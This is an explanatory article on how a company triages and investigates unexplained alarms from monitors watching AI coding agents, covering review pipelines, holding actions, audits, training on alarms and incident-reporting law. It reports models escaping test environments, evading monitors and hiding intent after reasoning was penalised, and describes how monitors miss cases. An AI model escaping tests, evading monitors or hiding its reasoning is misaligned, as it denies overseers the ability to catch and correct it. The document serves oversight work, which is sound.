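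A layered system can run checks that take little compute on everything and save more compute-intensive checks for very few cases. At the company's looser setting, the first monitor would flag 9 bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones a day. Suppose a reviewing model passes on 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, and an investigating agent then passes on 90% of the remaining bad sessions and 10% of the remaining harmless ones. People would receive about 17 cases a day, of which seven would be bad, but the two later stages would discard nearly two of the nine bad sessions.

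Alarms like the billing one are especially likely to be lost this way. A reviewing model that reads the transcript will probably find nothing odd, like the engineer's colleague, and dismiss the alarm. The company can guard against this by sending people a few activation alarms each day, even if the reviewing model has dismissed them.

OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and runs red-team exercises, in which people try to get past the monitors. Somebody had already noticed the recorded incidents, so testing on them may make the system look better than it is. Audits of ordinary traffic help because they can turn up cases that no monitor flagged.

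### What OpenAI tells its customers about a flag

OpenAI also monitors customers' agents that run on its Astra models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review but does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. The alert sent to the developer contains only an ID, which the developer's software uses to look up the details. The reason for the flag can be missing, for example when OpenAI processes the customer's requests without retaining the data. When a reason is given, it describes only a category of concern.

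If OpenAI blocks a conversation, it asks the developer to do three things:

- Send no further actions for that conversation, and do not retry the work automatically.
- Keep the request and response IDs, the tool calls and the application's own records.
- Show the error to the person responsible, who should compare what the agent did with the intended work and review any changes already made.

The developer has to review past changes because the monitor runs alongside the agent, which may finish a harmful action before the flag appears. An alert can also include a notice that OpenAI paused the request, but this means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the developer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

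OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* similarly advises ordinary users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it is appropriate to continue. If they believe the agent acted safely, they can let it continue where the product allows it, and the monitor stays active. Developers using OpenAI's API have no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

### More cases than anyone can investigate

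Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios in September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments, tried to avoid monitors or taken other steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said the total could grow well beyond that. The incidents include failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

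The total is high partly because developers run many tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $300 of AI model time per transcript. At that price, investigating 30,000 incidents with one transcript each would cost $9 million, not counting the human investigators' pay. In these incidents, somebody could at least say what the model had done. It will be hard to justify spending the same investigators' time on an anomaly score when nothing in the transcript looks odd, so the company needs a procedure that works even if most alarms are never fully investigated.

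### Six steps for an alarm with no known cause

1. Take a holding action that matches the harm the agent could do.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Look for a second signal from an independent source.
4. Set a deadline.
5. Name one person who may let the work resume.
6. If nobody finds the cause, record the alarm as "closed without explanation", and later review such cases in groups.

The first step can't depend on what went wrong, because nobody knows yet. It can depend on what the agent is able to reach. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. The company can work out both before any alarm occurs and write the responses down in advance:

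| What the agent could affect | Holding action | First deadline | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private copy of the code | Keep the changes out of the product until someone has read them | Three working days | A senior engineer from another team |
| Live systems or customer records | Pause the task and remove the agent's ability to make changes | 24 hours | The security lead on duty |
| Payments, or the monitor itself | Pause all agents doing the same kind of work | Four hours | The head of engineering |

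For each row, the company has already estimated the probability that a model is compromised, using the cost and probability rules described earlier, so the engineer on duty doesn't have to.

The company should preserve evidence at almost the same time as it takes the holding action, and sometimes before. The 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that some malicious programs regularly contact another machine and destroy the data on the infected computer if a responder disconnects it and the contact fails. Shutting down an agent session can also destroy evidence by deleting its temporary files. The company should copy the transcript, the activations, the files the agent read, the server log and the exact versions of the model and monitor. It should also keep a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm, since investigators will need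 them for comparison.

A customer that relies on OpenAI's alerts should be especially careful to keep its own records. OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history and that a lookup can fail because a record is missing or incomplete. Without its own records, the customer may have an unexplained alarm and nothing to investigate. Keeping everything forever would create privacy risks, so the customer should set one retention period for ordinary sessions and a longer one for flagged sessions.

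The company should begin the first hold without waiting for a second signal, because waiting would give a fast-moving fault or intruder more time. Later measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the product, should usually wait for independent evidence. Two language models that read the same transcript provide little such evidence, particularly if they come from the same developer. A lack of confirmation should lower an alarm's priority only if the second source would probably have detected the problem if it were real.

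Without a deadline, a hold can stay in place for months because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it, or someone can quietly remove it because it is in the way. NIST's guide advises responders to decide in advance how long a containment measure should last, such as four hours for an emergency fix or two weeks for a temporary one. When the company's deadline passes, the case should go to someone more senior instead of the hold lapsing automatically. That person extends the hold, replaces it with a less disruptive one or ends it, and writes down why.

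The company can ask the engineer whose session raised the alarm for information, but someone else should decide whether the work resumes. The engineer knows best what the agent was supposed to do, which is a good argument for OpenAI's practice of showing users the findings and letting some of them continue. But if someone has stolen the engineer's account, the thief will see the findings and approve the work. Even honest users want to finish their task and may not read the findings closely.

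It also helps to name an individual rather than a department. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, a spokesperson told Mills that training would resume "only when we are confident" about additional safeguards and alignment improvements. The condition is sensible, but the statement leaves open whose confidence counts and what evidence would be enough. Everyone affected inside a company should know who decides and what evidence that person needs.

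The last step is to give unexplained alarms their own category, "closed without explanation", which means that the investigation has ended and the cause is unknown. If reviewers can choose only between "incident" and "false alarm", they will label most unexplained cases false alarms, and the company will think its monitor is worse and its agents are safer than the evidence shows. The file should record what the investigators ruled out and what would make them reopen the case.

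Reviewing these files together can reveal patterns that no single file shows. Suppose the company has 60 files after three months, and eight involve a software library that appears in only 3% of all sessions. If the library had nothing to do with the alarms, the chance of finding it in eight or more files would be about 1 in 2,400. But if the engineers compared the files on 1,000 such features, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one coincidence this strong. They should therefore treat the library as a lead and test it on the next three months' alarms.

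### Should the agent stop or carry on by default?

One reason to stop the agent after a flag is that, if the monitor reviews actions only after they happen, the agent can do more damage while people decide what the flag meant. Stopping also makes someone pay attention, because the user wants the work to resume.

Those who favour carrying on can point out that nearly all alarms are false when bad sessions are rare. Users who keep losing their work will look for ways to avoid the monitor. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage, for instance when it has moved half of a customer database to a new system. An attacker who knows that strange text stops agents could put some in a shared file and halt the company's work.

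Whether an agent should stop by default after an unexplained alarm depends on its next action. An agent working on a private copy of the code can continue, because the company can throw the copy away. An agent about to delete records, send data outside the company or make a payment should stop until someone approves. An agent partway through a change that would be unsafe to abandon should finish or reverse the change before stopping, and engineers should decide in advance which it should do.

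Companies may not realise whether an alarm stops their agent by default. OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if it can recognise later requests as part of it, which depends on how the developer's software preserves the context. In other monitored cases, OpenAI can send an alert, but the agent continues. This system does not monitor requests made through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks apply. A company that moves an agent between interfaces could therefore change its response to alarms without meaning to.

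### Should a high score alone raise an alarm's priority?

Sorting alarms by score is simple and quick, and it lets reviewers focus their limited time on the cases scored as most unusual. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean serious harm, since the payroll translation that scored 40 was harmless.

The company can prioritize alarms better by estimating the expected loss for each one. This is the share of past alarms in the same score range that turned out to be bad, multiplied by the damage the agent could have done. Suppose 4% of alarms scoring between 6 and 8 were bad, but only 1% of those above 20, because old programs cause most of the extreme scores. An alarm scoring 7 in a session where the agent could do $50,000 in damage has an expected loss of $2,000. An alarm scoring 40 in a session where it could do $1,000 in damage has an expected loss of $10, so the company should review that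 alarm later.

These shares come from past cases, and a new kind of failure might produce scores the company has never seen. So it is worth reserving a few review slots a day for the most extreme scores, whatever their expected loss, and a few more for randomly chosen alarms. The random reviews also help correct the estimates, because if reviewers never opened low-priority alarms, the company would never learn that some of them were serious.

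### Should developers train models on the alarms?

A developer can use alarms in training in three ways. It can retrain the monitor to make fewer mistakes. It can train the model on misbehaviour that people have confirmed, for example by showing the model how to do the same task safely. Or it can penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

The third option is the most dangerous. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a language model to read other models' written reasoning and detect when they exploit loopholes. Penalising the models' "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. OpenAI now aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on written reasoning, because the reasoning is useful for monitoring only while it stays informative and readable.

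Developers sometimes fail to follow such a rule. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning harder to monitor, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A small amount of this training may therefore do little visible harm, but that is weak evidence that doing it deliberately and at scale would be safe.

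It is reasonable to train a model against confirmed misbehaviour, because monitors will miss some cases and leave users exposed. This argument doesn't extend to an unexplained alarm, because nobody knows what the model should have done differently, and the training can reliably reduce only the alarm itself.

Training on confirmed cases still carries some of the same risk. People mostly confirm cases that a monitor has flagged, so training rarely corrects misbehaviour that no monitor can detect. A developer can check for this by keeping at least one monitor out of training. If alarms fall by 90% on the monitor used in training but by only 10% on the held-out monitor, the model has probably learnt to avoid the first monitor rather than behave better.

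### How can an auditor check the system?

Auditors can plant test cases, examine work that raised no alarm and reopen closed files.

The auditor should follow planted cases, which are sessions that testers have designed to contain something harmful, all the way to a human decision. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts but not how many reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard transcripts that the monitors flagged. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but if employees notice only obvious cases, this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

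Suppose a monitor flags 95% of planted cases, later filters pass on 70% of those, and human reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. Only 53% of the planted cases then lead to any response, although the company could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate. The number of planted cases also matters, because if an auditor plants 20 and all of them reach a person, the system could still be losing up to 14% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level.

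GovAI recommends that developers report four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each kind of use
- the share of planted attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making planted attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise. This is harder for monitors that read activations, because a transcript written by testers may produce different activations from one in which the model chose the same actions itself. The auditor can instead plant a fault in the agent's surroundings, such as hidden instructions in a test file, and let the agent run. Some planted alarms should have a cause that reviewers can't discover from the transcript. The auditor can then check whether reviewers kept the hold in place, saved the evidence and avoided inventing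 an explanation.

The time an incident went unnoticed can be revealing. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the earliest incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened the previous October. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in all six reports during the preceding six months. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the earliest incident.

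Random samples of unflagged work can show how much a monitor misses in ordinary use. At its stricter setting, the company's monitor catches about 150 bad sessions a month and misses another 150. A 5% sample of a month's unflagged sessions would contain 1.5 million, including about seven or eight of the missed ones. No team can read that many, so a language model has to screen them first. If it wrongly picks out 0.01% of the harmless sessions, people will have to read about 160 sessions a month.

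Suppose they confirm eight as bad. Dividing by 5% gives an estimate of 160 missed sessions, so the monitor catches about 48% of bad sessions. With only eight cases, the true number missed could be from about 70 to 315, and the catch rate between about one-third and two-thirds. The estimate also assumes that the language model detects every bad session in the sample. Both the monitor and the audit will miss any that look normal in the transcript.

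The auditor reopens a random sample of closed files and gives them to reviewers who don't know the original verdict. If the new reviewers disagree with the verdict on six of 50 files closed as false alarms, the company should find out what the first reviewers missed. For files closed without explanation, the auditor should also check whether they contain enough evidence for anyone to investigate again. Finally, the auditor should look for reasons that appear suspiciously often. If reviewers attributed a third of all alarms to "unusual language", they may have been using it as a convenient label.

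An outsider may find problems that employees overlook or would rather not report. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. The first three claims are that monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect a model operating without authorisation, and that the monitors are trusted. The third claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor that shares the agent's faults may overlook them.

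GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. A yearly audit would be less useful, because what the monitors catch can change within a day if the company introduces a new model or interface or changes one filter. The evaluators should choose their own samples, because a company that chooses the files can leave out the embarrassing ones.

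### Does the law require a report before anyone knows the cause?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and the EU's code of practice do not require developers to report an alarm just because it is unexplained. But once a developer knows that a serious incident has occurred, none of them lets it wait for a full diagnosis before reporting it.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. It doesn't have to state a cause, and the developer can amend it later.

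However, an incident must fit one of four definitions, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke this, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither an anomaly score nor a probe named "deception" can establish that an incident meets any of these definitions.

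New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. In the version that the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours could start when a developer learnt enough to reasonably believe that a safety incident had occurred, so it might have to report before it was certain of the incident, let alone its cause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline.

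The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. For high-risk AI systems, a separate rule requires a report once the provider has established that the system caused the incident, or a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider normally has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, and may send an incomplete report first. "Caused" refers to the system's part in the harm, so a provider that knows its system shut down a power grid must report this even if it has no idea why the system did so.

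Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to send a first report on an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. They then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report afterwards. This suits unexplained incidents because the first report does not have to be conclusive.

These duties fall mainly on developers, so the software company's supplier would have to meet them. The company has its own duties under other laws. For example, if the billing session had exposed Europeans' personal data, EU data protection law would normally require the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, but would let it supply the details in stages.

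OpenAI's voluntary framework covers less serious events than these laws do. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and OpenAI may issue an initial notice before the investigation ends. OpenAI says the framework favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

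Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there is "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". A sensible standard could require developers to publish how many alarms they closed without explanation, and to report individual alarms that led to a major holding action. It would not require them to publish every alarm, since nearly all would be false and the serious ones would be hard to find among them.

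### The billing session, step by step

The billing service handles payments, so the alarm falls in the last row of the company's table. The engineer on duty copies the transcript, the saved activations, the six files and the server log. She then pauses all agents working on billing code and keeps the eleven changed lines out of the product. This takes 20 minutes and doesn't require a theory of what happened.

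Next she looks for an independent signal. The "deception" probe also fired, but she gives it little weight because it reads the same model's activations. The server log matches the transcript and shows no contact with unfamiliar machines. The tests pass when she runs them herself, and the old and new code produce the same bills for 500 past customers, except where the fix was meant to change them. This evidence makes a false report or a stolen account less likely, but it does little to rule out a backdoor that this session did not fully activate.

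At the four-hour deadline, the head of engineering extends the pause to two days. The pause costs $2,000 a day, so on the earlier figures it stops being worthwhile after two and a half days. By the end of the second day, the investigators know that the score is repeatable and depends on the fourth file. It probably also depends on the new version of the model. The head of engineering replaces the pause with a cheaper measure. Agents can work on billing code again, but only with the previous version of the model, and a person has to read any change made in a session that opens the fourth file.

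The company sends its findings to the supplier. It has no evidence of harm or a data breach, so it does not have to report anything to a regulator. After another week, the Hungarian hypothesis has failed and nobody has a better one, so the head of engineering closes the file with the alarm still unexplained. The file lists the eight similar sessions and says that the investigation will reopen if another session departs from normal in the same direction. Nobody adds the billing session to the trusted set or asks the supplier to remove the alarm through training.

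Three months later, an auditor picks the file at random and gives it to an engineer who has not seen the verdict. Because the company kept the activations, the engineer can repeat the main tests in an afternoon. He can't explain the score either. The previous version of the model stays on the billing service until the supplier replies.
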